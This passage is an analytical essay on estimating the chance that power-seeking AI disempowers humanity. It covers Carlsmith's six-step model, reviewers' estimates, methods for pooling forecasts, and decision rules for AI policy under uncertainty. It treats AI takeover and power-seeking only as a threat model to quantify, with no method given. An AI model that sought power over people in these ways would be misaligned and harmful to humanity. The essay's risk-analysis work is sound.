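The best-known model of this kind is by Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It concerns AI systems that make plans, understand what they would gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. Carlsmith estimated the chance that such systems cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave a probability for each of six steps, assuming each time that the earlier steps had happened:

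1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion: 65%.
5. Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.
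6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without changing the figures for the six steps. He had never put much weight on the exact number. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations came to mind, and low and high values for the steps gave overall estimates of about 1% and 40%. The model also leaves out some scenarios, such as people misusing AI, or building dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive.

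Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the draft, and twelve of them let Carlsmith publish their probabilities, which he collected in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). In 2023 Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked 21 superforecasters to estimate probabilities for the same steps.

| Reviewer | Feasible | Incentives | Hard to align | Great damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
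|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | merged | 95% | merged | merged | 95% | above 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
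| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Superforecasters, medians | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
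| Anonymous computer scientist | above 99% | 50% | none given | above 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The highest and lowest overall estimates differ by a factor of nearly four million, or more than six orders of magnitude. Without the two lowest reviewers, the factor is still about 190. The reviewers' estimates stayed far apart even though they used the same model, but their answers to its individual questions show where they disagree. Thorstad's total is so low almost entirely because of two answers, 0.1% for the difficulty of alignment and 0.5% for disempowerment. If he had given Carlsmith's 40% for both, his total would have been 0.7%.

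Thorstad (2026) has since defended his doubts at more length in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different goals would all tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He examines the leading defences of the thesis and finds that none establishes a strong enough version. If he is right, Carlsmith's 40% for the difficulty of alignment has less support than it seemed to have. But a thesis that nobody has established may still be true, and justifying an estimate of one in a thousand would take something closer to showing that it is false.

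The model also shows how new evidence would change each estimate. Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress since 2021, so the feasibility step most needs revision. If such systems are now certain to be feasible by 2070, Carlsmith's estimate rises from 5% to 8% and Aschenbrenner's from 0.5% to 2%. Wallace's rises from 2% to 17%, because his low total came mostly from expecting AI to take longer. His estimate would then be higher than Carlsmith's, although neither would have changed his view of what happens once the systems exist.

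### Does multiplying push the answer down?

Several reviewers suspected that the six-step form produces low numbers. Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, wrote in a comment on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that he was surprised his probabilities for the six steps multiplied to 0.4%, since he would have expected a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's probabilities multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall, partly because he distrusted the method.

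Carlsmith had described two ways this could happen. People may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true, and so treat the steps as less connected than they are. They may also be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, in which case every extra step lowers the final estimate. If a modeller adds ten steps that are certain to happen and a cautious respondent gives each one 90%, the final estimate falls by almost two-thirds.

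As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument in three steps (65%, 35% and 20%) and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was weak reassurance, because he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six steps. He also pointed out that a direct guess has the opposite problem, since it can hide how many things have to happen. Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that an estimate of 5% means being 95% sure that no such disaster happens before 2070, which seemed to him "an awful lot of confidence". Soares and Lifland wanted to start from what has to go right for humanity to survive, which can turn a low estimate into a high one, as with the sceptics and the concerned participants in 2023.

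The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps and much more optimistic about the last three. Their six medians multiply to 0.2%, but their median overall estimate was 1%. Neither figure is a mistake, but taking medians before multiplying can give a fifth of the answer that multiplying first gives.

### How modest uncertainty compounds

Suppose someone knows only that each of six steps has a probability between 30% and 90%. Multiplying the six probabilities gives a result between 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%, and 0.9⁶, or about 53%. These bounds differ by a factor of 729, although each step's probability varies only by a factor of three.

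Such bounds are as narrow as the person's claimed knowledge allows, and they still rule out estimates as low as one in a million or as high as 95%. But they are only as good as the limits on the steps, and Thorstad, for one, would not accept a floor of 30%. The bounds also don't show how likely the values between them are, and reaching either bound requires all six steps to be at the same extreme.

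How likely that is depends on whether the steps are connected. Suppose that every value between 30% and 90% is equally likely for each step. If the six steps vary independently, the middle 90% of totals runs from about 1% to 12%, and the mean is 4.7%. If they rise and fall together, perhaps because they all depend on how hard it is to control advanced AI, the same uncertainty about each step gives a middle 90% of about 0.1% to 43% and a mean of 11.4%. So a modeller who reports the narrower range is assuming that the steps vary independently, which seems doubtful for AI.

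Research on one step would still leave the bounds far apart. If researchers established that one of the six probabilities was exactly 60%, the bounds would become 0.15% and 35%, which differ by a factor of 243. Researchers would have to establish exact values for four of the six to bring the bounds within a factor of 10 of each other.

If a catastrophe requires every step, a strong argument that one step is unlikely can change the estimate much more than a strong argument that it is likely. If one step had a probability of 1%, the upper bound would drop from 53% to 0.6%, because the total can't be higher than the probability of the least likely step. If one step were certain, the lower bound would rise only from 0.07% to 0.24%.

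### Bates's 1.6%

Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, thought people who build such models pay too little attention to how the results are distributed. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Bates's entry for a prize from the Future Fund, a charitable funder, adapts Carlsmith's steps. It assumes that someone has invented AGI, sets no deadline, and adds a step to exclude catastrophes that people cause on purpose. Bates surveyed 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, 14 of whom called themselves experts to some degree. The respondents' average answers for the six steps multiply to 18.7%, or 29.6% for the self-described experts alone. Their direct estimates of the overall probability averaged somewhat higher, at 23.2% and 39.1%.

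Bates then tried a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to explain why we see no alien civilisations. For each of the six steps, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random, usually from a different respondent each time, and then multiplied the six answers together. It did this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%, and gave a best estimate of about 1.6%.

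Many results are low because one low answer shrinks the product, and a high answer can't raise it again. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product at 1.3%.

However, the 1.6% comes more from the kind of average than from the sampling. It is a geometric mean of odds, explained below. The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 results was 9.65%, six times as high. When the draws are independent, the arithmetic mean of the products should equal the product of each step's arithmetic mean, which Bates calculated as 9.74%. The sampling therefore shows how lopsided the results are, but it doesn't lower their arithmetic mean.

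The main objection to the 1.6% is that decisions based on expected loss depend on the arithmetic mean. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of L, and you think its probability is equally likely to be 1% or 33%. Your expected loss is 0.5 × 0.01 × L + 0.5 × 0.33 × L, or 17% of L, and nearly all of it comes from the higher value. Similarly, the 5% of Bates's results that were 50% or higher add at least 2.5 percentage points to the mean, which is more than the entire 1.6%. Anyone who took the simulation as their own view and then bet at 1.6% would therefore underestimate their expected loss.

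Bates replied that no single average is much use here, and gave the example of a house that seems to have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder tells the owner that one local electrician, Smith, did terrible work. If Smith wired the house, the chance of fire is 50% a year; otherwise it is about 1%. The owner should replace the wiring in the first case and do very little in the second, so finding out who did the wiring would be much better than preparing for a 10% risk. Bates thinks funders should likewise spend more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world.

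This is a good argument for research, but it answers the objection only if the research can be finished in time. An owner who has to buy insurance before finding out about Smith should still pay a price based on the 10%.

There is also a problem with reading the simulation as a description of possible worlds. One respondent might answer 50% because the outcome seems to be pure luck. Another might answer 50% because alignment could be very easy or very hard, so that the risk is either 1% or 99%. The simulation treats these answers as identical, although the respondents have quite different views about how likely a low-risk world is. It measures disagreement between respondents, and concluding that half of the possible worlds are safe is a further step.

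Mixing different people's answers also distorts the result. One reader of the essay imagined a person who gives 10% at all six steps and another who gives 99% at all six. Multiplied together, their answers come to one in a million and 94%, so someone who doesn't know which person to believe should say about 47%. If a computer picks between the two at random for each step, the mean falls to 2.6%, because most draws combine optimism about some steps with pessimism about others, a view neither person holds. When Bates kept each respondent's six answers together, the arithmetic mean rose from about 9.6% to 17.3% and the geometric mean of odds from 1.6% to 2.3%. When Bates instead dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7%. The distribution stayed lopsided after these changes, but the claim that the risk is probably below 3%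 looks much less secure.

### Four ways to pool five estimates

The choice of average matters just as much when there is no model at all, only a list of people's estimates. Take five estimates that are spread roughly like the published ones: 0.01%, 0.4%, 3%, 25% and 95%. There are four common rules for pooling them:

- The arithmetic mean adds them up and divides by five.
- The median takes the middle one.
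- The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fifth root.
- The geometric mean of odds first turns each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), then takes the geometric mean of the odds and turns the result back into a probability.

| Rule | All five | Without the 95% | Without the 0.01% | With 0.0001% in place of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 24.7% | 7.1% | 30.9% | 24.7% |
| Median | 3% | 1.7% | 14% | 3% |
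| Geometric mean | 2.0% | 0.7% | 7.3% | 0.8% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.7% | 0.8% | 14.3% | 1.5% |

The same five opinions can therefore give anything from 2% to almost 25%. The choice of average also matters for real estimates. The overall figures from Carlsmith's twelve reviewers have an arithmetic mean of about 17% but a median of just under 3%.

The arithmetic mean is exactly right if one of the five people has the correct probability and you have no idea who. *Average probabilities, not log odds* starts from a similar case, in which two experts say 1% and 10% and a reader can't tell whom to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. The arithmetic mean suits rival models that can't both be true, but differences between low estimates barely affect it. If the most optimistic person in the table had good reason to lower their estimate from one in ten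 thousand to one in a million, the mean would still be 24.7%.

Taking the median means treating only the order of the estimates as important, not the distances between them. This limits the effect of an absurd answer, but it also gives a well-informed outlier no extra influence.

The plain geometric mean has a more basic defect, which is that its probabilities of catastrophe and of avoiding it don't add to 100%, although one or the other must happen. For the five people's estimates, it gives 2.0% for catastrophe and 51.5% for avoiding it, a total of 53.5%. Scaling both figures up so that they add to 100% gives 3.7% for catastrophe, the same result as the geometric mean of odds.

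The geometric mean of odds treats each estimate as a separate reading of the same evidence and gives all of them equal weight. One advantage is that if some news doubled everyone's odds, you would get the same updated probability, 7.1%, whether you pooled the estimates before or after the news. With the arithmetic mean, you would get 39.6% if you pooled them before the news and 28.8% if you pooled them after.

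Defenders of the arithmetic mean can reasonably reply that the people with high estimates thought the news more likely, so they deserve more weight once it arrives. If you adjust the weights accordingly, the arithmetic mean also gives 39.6% either way. The choice of average then depends again on whether just one of the five people is right or each of them knows part of the answer.

Tests on ordinary forecasts slightly favour the geometric mean of odds. It beat the arithmetic mean on roughly 850 resolved Metaculus questions, but giving more weight to recently updated forecasts made a bigger difference than the choice between the two. It's unclear how far such results apply to extinction, where the estimates are much further apart. The geometric mean of odds is also very sensitive to zeros that people add after the decimal point for emphasis. In the table, two more zeros in one person's estimate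 cut the pooled figure from 3.7% to 1.5%.

Choosing any of these rules involves a judgment about whether the people at the extremes are careless or know something the others don't. Evidence theory has other pooling rules, such as Dempster's and Yager's, which differ in how they handle conflicting sources. The result also depends on who is asked, and no rule can correct for that. Leaving out the person who said 95% cuts the arithmetic mean from 24.7% to 7.1%, and cuts the geometric mean of odds by a larger factor, from 3.7% to 0.8%. The choice of respondents can therefore change the pooled number about as much as the choice of formula, and a reader who sees only the final figure can't tell how either choice was made.

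## When a wide range settles a decision

Pooling gives a decision-maker one number, but nobody needs to choose a pooling formula when every estimate in the range leads to the same decision. Other decisions change within the range. You can tell whether a decision depends on the estimate by comparing the policy's cost with the loss it can be expected to prevent.

### The decision threshold

Suppose that a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss of L. A government that does nothing faces an expected loss of pL. If it adopts a policy that costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk, the probability falls to (1 − r)p, and the total expected loss becomes C + (1 − r)pL. The policy is worth its cost when C + (1 − r)pL is less than pL, which simplifies to

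p > C / (rL).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability above which the policy is worth its cost.

In an invented example, L is $4,000 trillion and a government's advisers give values of p that differ by a factor of 500, from 0.1% to 50%. The government is considering a $10 billion safety programme that would remove 1% of the risk. The programme's threshold is $10 billion / (0.01 × $4,000 trillion), or 0.025%, which is a quarter of the lowest estimate. The programme is therefore a robust policy, meaning that it is worth its cost at every probability in the range. The adviser at 0.1% expects it to prevent $40 billion of losses, and the adviser at 50% expects it to prevent $20 trillion.

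The government could also halt AI development, which would cost $50 trillion and halve the risk. The halt is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above $50 trillion / (0.5 × $4,000 trillion), or 2.5%. The advisers' estimates fall on both sides of 2.5%, so their disagreement matters for this decision.

Narrowing the range through research helps only if it moves one end past the threshold. Raising the lowest estimate from 0.1% to 5% would settle the argument about the halt, because every estimate would then be above the threshold. Lowering the highest estimate from 50% to 5% would narrow the range about nine times as much, in percentage points, but the argument would remain unsettled because the threshold would still fall within the range.

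The formula depends on how much a policy changes the probability, rp, as well as on the probability itself. To be worth its cost, the programme has to lower the chance of catastrophe by at least one in 400,000, and the halt has to lower it by at least 1.25 percentage points. A P(doom) estimate doesn't include how much a policy would lower the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 90% and thinks that nothing can reduce it has no reason to support either policy.

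In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. This calculation doesn't need an estimate of the total risk, provided that 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point. If it meant a thousandth of a 1% risk, the figure would be about 80,000.

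Unfortunately, r may be as uncertain as p. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. Gan models a regulator who promises both to cap the monthly danger from an AI company's systems and to delay the company's progress by no more than a year. In the paper's main scenario, development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and safety research has to make the final system about 57 times safer to meet the cap. However well the regulator knows the original risk, it can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

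In the invented example, if the halt removed only 5% of the risk instead of half, its threshold would rise from 2.5% to 25%. If a halt in one country handed the lead to a less careful rival, it could increase the risk, making r negative, and then no probability of catastrophe would justify it.

### Rules for choosing with a range

A government whose range straddles a threshold could pick a single probability and act on it. It could also keep the whole range, an approach called imprecise probability, but it would then need a rule for choosing among policies that look better at some probabilities and worse at others. The table gives each option's expected loss in trillions of dollars, including the cost of the policy.

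| Option | Expected loss at 0.1% | Expected loss at 50% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4.00 | 2,000 | 950 |
| Programme | 3.97 | 1,980 | 930 |
| Halt | 52 | 1,050 | 48 |

The most permissive rule in common use is probably maximality, which rejects an option only if some other option is better at every probability in the set. It rules out doing nothing here, because the programme is better by $30 billion at 0.1% and by about $20 trillion at 50%. It permits both the programme and the halt, because the programme is better below a probability of about 2.55% and the halt is better above it. That figure is slightly higher than the 2.5% at which the halt breaks even with doing nothing, because the programme is a better alternative. Maximality therefore still restricts the government's choice, although some critics say that it lets a government do whatever it already wanted.

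The programme lowers the expected loss at every probability in the range, even though the ranges of expected loss with and without it overlap. The expected loss is between $4 trillion and $2,000 trillion without the programme and between $3.97 trillion and $1,980 trillion with it. An official who compared only these ranges might conclude that nobody can tell which option is better. It would be a mistake to reject the programme for that reason, because the true probability, whatever it is, is the same in both cases, so the options should be compared at one probability at a time.

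Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares maximality with E-admissibility, a stricter rule that permits an option only if it is the best one at some probability in the set. In the example so far, both rules permit the programme and the halt. They differ if the government considers a partial halt that costs $27 trillion and removes a quarter of the risk. Maximality permits the partial halt because it beats the full halt at 0.1% and beats the programme at 50%. E-admissibility rejects it because either the programme or the full halt is better at every probability. This rejection seems right, since tossing a coin between the programme and the full halt would give a lower expected loss than the partial halt at every probability.

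Other rules usually select a single option. The worst-case rule picks the option whose highest expected loss is smallest, which is the halt, at $1,050 trillion. However low the other estimates were, this rule would favour the halt over the programme if the highest estimate exceeded 2.55%, even if only one adviser in a hundred gave that estimate.

Minimax regret takes some account of both ends of the range by picking the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret at a given probability is its expected loss minus the expected loss of the best option at that probability. The halt has a regret of about $48 trillion if the probability is 0.1%, and the programme has a regret of $930 trillion if it is 50%. Minimax regret therefore picks the halt again.

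*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse these two rules because both guard against bad outcomes. However, they can lead to different choices. If the highest estimate were 4%, the worst-case rule would still favour the halt, with an expected loss of $130 trillion against $158 trillion for the programme. But minimax regret would favour the programme, because its largest regret would be only $28 trillion, against $48 trillion for the halt. Climate researchers already use minimax regret where they can't agree on how to weight rival models. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses 100 model structures built from the published literature and ranks policies by their largest regret across possible futures.

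The Hurwicz rule takes a weighted average of the best and worst expected loss for each option. With all the weight on the best case, a government would choose the programme. It would switch to the halt once the weight on the worst case passed about 5%. Because all three expected losses rise with p, choosing a weight is the same as choosing a single probability between 0.1% and 50%. A weight of 5% corresponds to a probability of about 2.6%. A government that considers the choice of probability arbitrary would therefore have the same objection to the choice of weight.

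Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues explain in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that the worst-case rule, maximality and E-admissibility all reject an option if another has a better expected result at every probability in the set. So if some policy is better than doing nothing at every probability in the set, a government could reject doing nothing before its advisers had agreed on which of the three rules to use.

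But that conclusion depends on the lowest estimate. Suppose another adviser says 0.01%, the figure that the usual lists give as an upper limit for Yann LeCun. At that probability, the expected loss is $400 billion from doing nothing and $406 billion from the programme, including its cost. Doing nothing is now better by $6 billion at the low end of the range, so maximality permits all three options, even though the programme is better by about $20 trillion at the high end. The worst-case rule and minimax regret still pick the halt, and the Hurwicz rule still switches at a weight of about 5%.

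This is a serious weakness of maximality when estimates near zero are easy to find, as they are here. One optimist can make inaction permissible under maximality, just as one pessimist can make the halt compulsory under the worst-case rule. A government that uses either rule must first decide whose estimates to include, and it can't leave this to the forecasters, because they disagree about whose estimates should count.

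### What it is worth to learn more

A government that can't decide between the programme and the halt may want to pay for research first. Suppose it thinks the probability is either 0.1% or 50%, and gives the two equal weight. If it has to choose now, it should choose the halt, which has an average expected loss of $551 trillion. If it could first find out which probability was right, it would choose the programme at 0.1% and the halt at 50%, and its average expected loss would be $527 trillion. Finding out has a 50% chance of preventing an unnecessary halt that would waste $48 trillion, so it is worth about $24 trillion, or 2,400 times the cost of the programme.

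A fairly accurate study might be worth nothing. If it gave the right answer 80% of the time, whichever probability is correct, a reassuring result would still leave a 20% chance that the probability was 50%, so the government should act on a probability of about 10%. That is far above the 2.55% threshold, so the government should choose the halt anyway. The study would have to be right more than about 95% of the time to change the decision. At 99%, it would be worth about $19 trillion. The standard is so high because wrongly choosing the programme costs about 19 times as much as wrongly choosing the halt.

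The programme is worth its cost whether the probability is 0.1% or 50%, so finding out which is correct would not help in choosing between the programme and doing nothing. People who argue for more research on AI risk sometimes overlook this, and would delay the cheap precaution to get an estimate that is needed only for deciding on the expensive one.

Slowing development can also give society time to learn. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a society that learns about a technology both by developing it and by waiting. Development can't be undone, and waiting delays the benefits, but waiting also keeps open the option of halting later if the technology turns out to be too dangerous. This gives even a fairly optimistic government a reason to slow down, provided that the extra time produces information about the danger.

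The value of new evidence is harder to judge for someone who keeps a range of probabilities and refuses to weight its ends. Suppose the government finds reassuring evidence that is ten times as likely in a safe world as in one heading for catastrophe. Bayes' rule divides the odds of catastrophe by ten at both ends, so the range moves from 0.1%–50% to 0.01%–9%. The government still can't decide on the halt, and the programme is no longer justified across the whole range. Reassuring evidence can therefore leave the government with fewer firm conclusions.

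The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes two cases in which evidence fails to narrow a range. In the first, called dilation, evidence can make the range wider, which partly undermines the statistician I. J. Good's well-known result that learning has positive expected value. In the second, the range runs from 0% to 100% and never narrows, because no finite amount of evidence moves a probability of exactly zero or one. The answers in the 2023 survey of AI researchers covered that whole range, so anyone who adopted all of them as a set of probabilities could never learn anything about the risk.

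### Whether rational people can have ranges

Some philosophers think a perfectly rational person would always have a single probability, even when the evidence is too vague to support any particular number. Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) gives the example of a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say how confident you should be that the next object will be toothpaste. Defenders of imprecise probability would allow a range, such as 10% to 80%. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, says that such imprecise degrees of belief "are the proper response to unspecific evidence". The evidence about AI catastrophe is presumably better than the evidence about the bag, but it is also too vague to support a particular number.

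Elga objects that relying on ranges leads to bad decisions. Suppose someone offers you a bet that loses $10 if a certain claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Right afterwards, they offer you a second bet that wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. You know in advance that both offers are coming, and you learn nothing about the claim in between. If you accept both bets, you are certain to gain $5, so refusing both is a mistake, however likely you think the claim is.

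Someone who acts on a single probability never makes this mistake. They accept the bet against the claim if their probability is below 60% and the bet on the claim if it is above 40%, so they always accept at least one. But for someone with a range of 10% to 80%, the expected value of the bet against the claim runs from a $5 loss to a $12.50 gain, and the expected value of the bet on the claim runs from a $7.50 loss to a $10 gain. If they consider each bet separately, maximality allows them to refuse both, and the worst-case rule requires them to.

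Elga considers several ways to avoid this result and rejects them all. One is to bet according to the midpoint of the range, 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true would then be worth exactly $45. But if the evidence is too vague to justify a probability of exactly 45%, Elga argues, it is also too vague to justify a price of exactly $45. The same objection applies to using a fixed Hurwicz weight.

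Another way out is to adopt a plan under which anyone who refuses the bet against the claim must accept the bet on it. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. When someone offers her the bet on the claim, her beliefs and the possible payoffs are the same whether or not she has just refused the other bet. Elga sees no reason why she should have to accept it in one case but not the other.

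Defenders of ranges have answered in different ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga has conceded that one kind of rule for imprecise probabilities does forbid refusing both bets, as Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and others had pointed out. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, think that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that someone with a range can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. They also argue that the rule Chandler favours has odd consequences elsewhere. Sarah Moss, in *Credal Dilemmas* (2014), compares these choices to moral dilemmas and argues that our mixed intuitions about them support imprecise probabilities. The encyclopedia entry adds that even if there were no good decision rule, ranges might still describe people's beliefs correctly. (Its author, Seamus Bradley, is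 the Bradley of Bradley and Steele.)

Elga's objection seems weaker for a government than for Sally. A government can assess the two bets together, and maximality then rules out refusing both, because accepting both is better by $5 at every probability. Governments also have reasons Sally lacks to stick to their plans, such as budgets and treaties that other people rely on. A government therefore shouldn't turn down safeguards because the risk may be low, and then turn down AI investments because the risk may be high, without checking whether doing both would have been better than doing neither.

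Elga's conclusion wouldn't settle the argument about the halt in any case. He requires each rational person to have a single probability, but he leaves open whether different people may have different ones. Two ministers could meet his requirement with probabilities of 1% and 10%, which are on opposite sides of the threshold. Joyce, using an image he credits to Elga, describes a range as a committee whose members each have a definite opinion. That almost literally describes a cabinet or a panel of advisers, so a range is easier to justify for a group than for an individual.

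### Calculations with real costs

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to the combined risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a much higher threshold than the 10% of humanity used in the forecasting studies. They calculate a total risk of at least 17% per century, or about 1.85% per decade, from the philosopher Toby Ord's published estimates, which include 10% for AI over a century. They propose a package of measures for the United States that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and, in their judgment, reduce the ten-year risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

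Their calculation goes as follows:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion, comfortably more than the $400 billion cost.

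They consider it more reasonable to assume a reduction of 0.5 points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate. The benefit is then about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

The calculation correctly values a change in probability, but the size of that change is the authors' own judgment. To support it, they ask the reader to imagine many worlds like ours and accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The total risk still matters, because a policy can't remove more risk than there is. If the package always removes the same share of the risk, its threshold is about 1.1% per decade on the cautious assumptions and about 0.09% on the preferred ones. Someone who thinks the total risk is 0.2% could therefore accept or reject the package, depending on how effective they think it is.

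The AI part of the package is easier to defend. Shulman and Thornley expect AI safety and governance to cost at most $10 billion of the $400 billion. Even on their cautious assumptions, that would be worth spending if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by one in 65,000. But on those assumptions the loss from a catastrophe is only $646 trillion, because they count only American lives, discount them and assign each a low value. If the loss were $646 trillion instead of $4,000 trillion, the invented programme's threshold would be 0.15%, so the programme would no longer be robust over a range that starts at 0.1%.

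In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) compares AI risk with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He doesn't claim that this was the right amount. In his model, extinction either happens or doesn't after ten years, and spending beforehand lowers its probability with diminishing returns. He assumes a 1% risk, of which spending can remove at most half, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He values each life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations.

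On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best share falls to 8.3%, and at 0.1% it falls to zero. Here too, there is a threshold below which even the first dollar of spending costs more than the reduction in risk is worth. Jones's approximate formula gives a threshold of roughly 0.3% when the other assumptions stay fixed.

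Jones's spending has a higher threshold than the AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package because he assumes that money buys much less safety. If we take GDP to be America's, about $28 trillion, even the first dollars spent in his main case each remove only about a twentieth as much risk as a dollar spent on their package. The two calculations use similar values for a life, so the thresholds differ largely because of r.

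To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, drawing the risk evenly from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in about 33%. When he let the risk go up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the share of runs with no spending fell to about 13%.

These averages are less directly useful than they look. Each run finds the best share for a government that knows the risk and how well spending works. A real government has to choose one share without knowing either, and its best choice may differ from the average of the best shares across runs. An even draw from 0% to 2% also gives risks below 0.1% only a 5% chance, so it gives little weight to the lowest published estimates. The threshold is more relevant to the range, because a government that takes both 0.1% and 10% seriously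 can't conclude from this model that it should spend anything unless it assigns weights to the two estimates or expects spending to be more effective than Jones does.

The highest risk worth accepting to build advanced AI at all can vary even more than the probability estimates. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) considers a planner who can keep ordinary growth of 1.75% a year or accept an AI takeover that raises growth to 30% but might kill everyone immediately. The planner's choice depends on the coefficient of risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With a discount rate of 3%, the planner should accept a risk of at most about 45% if the coefficient is 1, about 0.28% if it is 1.5, and about 0.001% if it is 2. (The paper's text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but its table gives it as the fraction 0.0028.)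 These thresholds differ by a factor of nearly 40,000, so people who agreed on P(doom) could still disagree about whether to build advanced AI if they valued enormous wealth differently.

### Tiny probabilities of huge losses

The threshold C/(rL) approaches zero as the loss L grows. If L includes everyone who might live in the future, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction could seem to justify almost any sacrifice. Blaise Pascal similarly argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth living as a believer. Critics object that such reasoning would let tiny probabilities of huge losses dominate every choice, so anyone with a frightening enough story could demand any amount of money.

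The objection doesn't apply to the invented programme over its original range, because the case for funding it doesn't rely on a minute probability or an unlimited loss. The $4,000 trillion loss is only about $12 million for each of 330 million Americans. The objection applies to someone who shares David Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% and still wants to fund the programme. They would need to assume a loss of more than $5 million trillion, 1,250 times as large, and could hardly reach that figure without counting future generations.

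Shulman and Thornley accept a version of the objection. They say the usual argument from future generations "overshoots", because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk. For example, it could justify paying researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or cutting pensions and medical care to build underground refuges. Voters wouldn't accept this, so they base their case on what people alive today would pay for their own safety. About 80% of the life-years their package saves would go to Americans alive today. On the cautious assumptions, that share is worth $517 billion, which is still more than the package would cost.

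This uses citizens' willingness to pay to limit L, without settling how much future people matter. It is a reasonable way to set a budget in a democracy, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks future people matter as much as we do and that a government should act accordingly, however its citizens vote.

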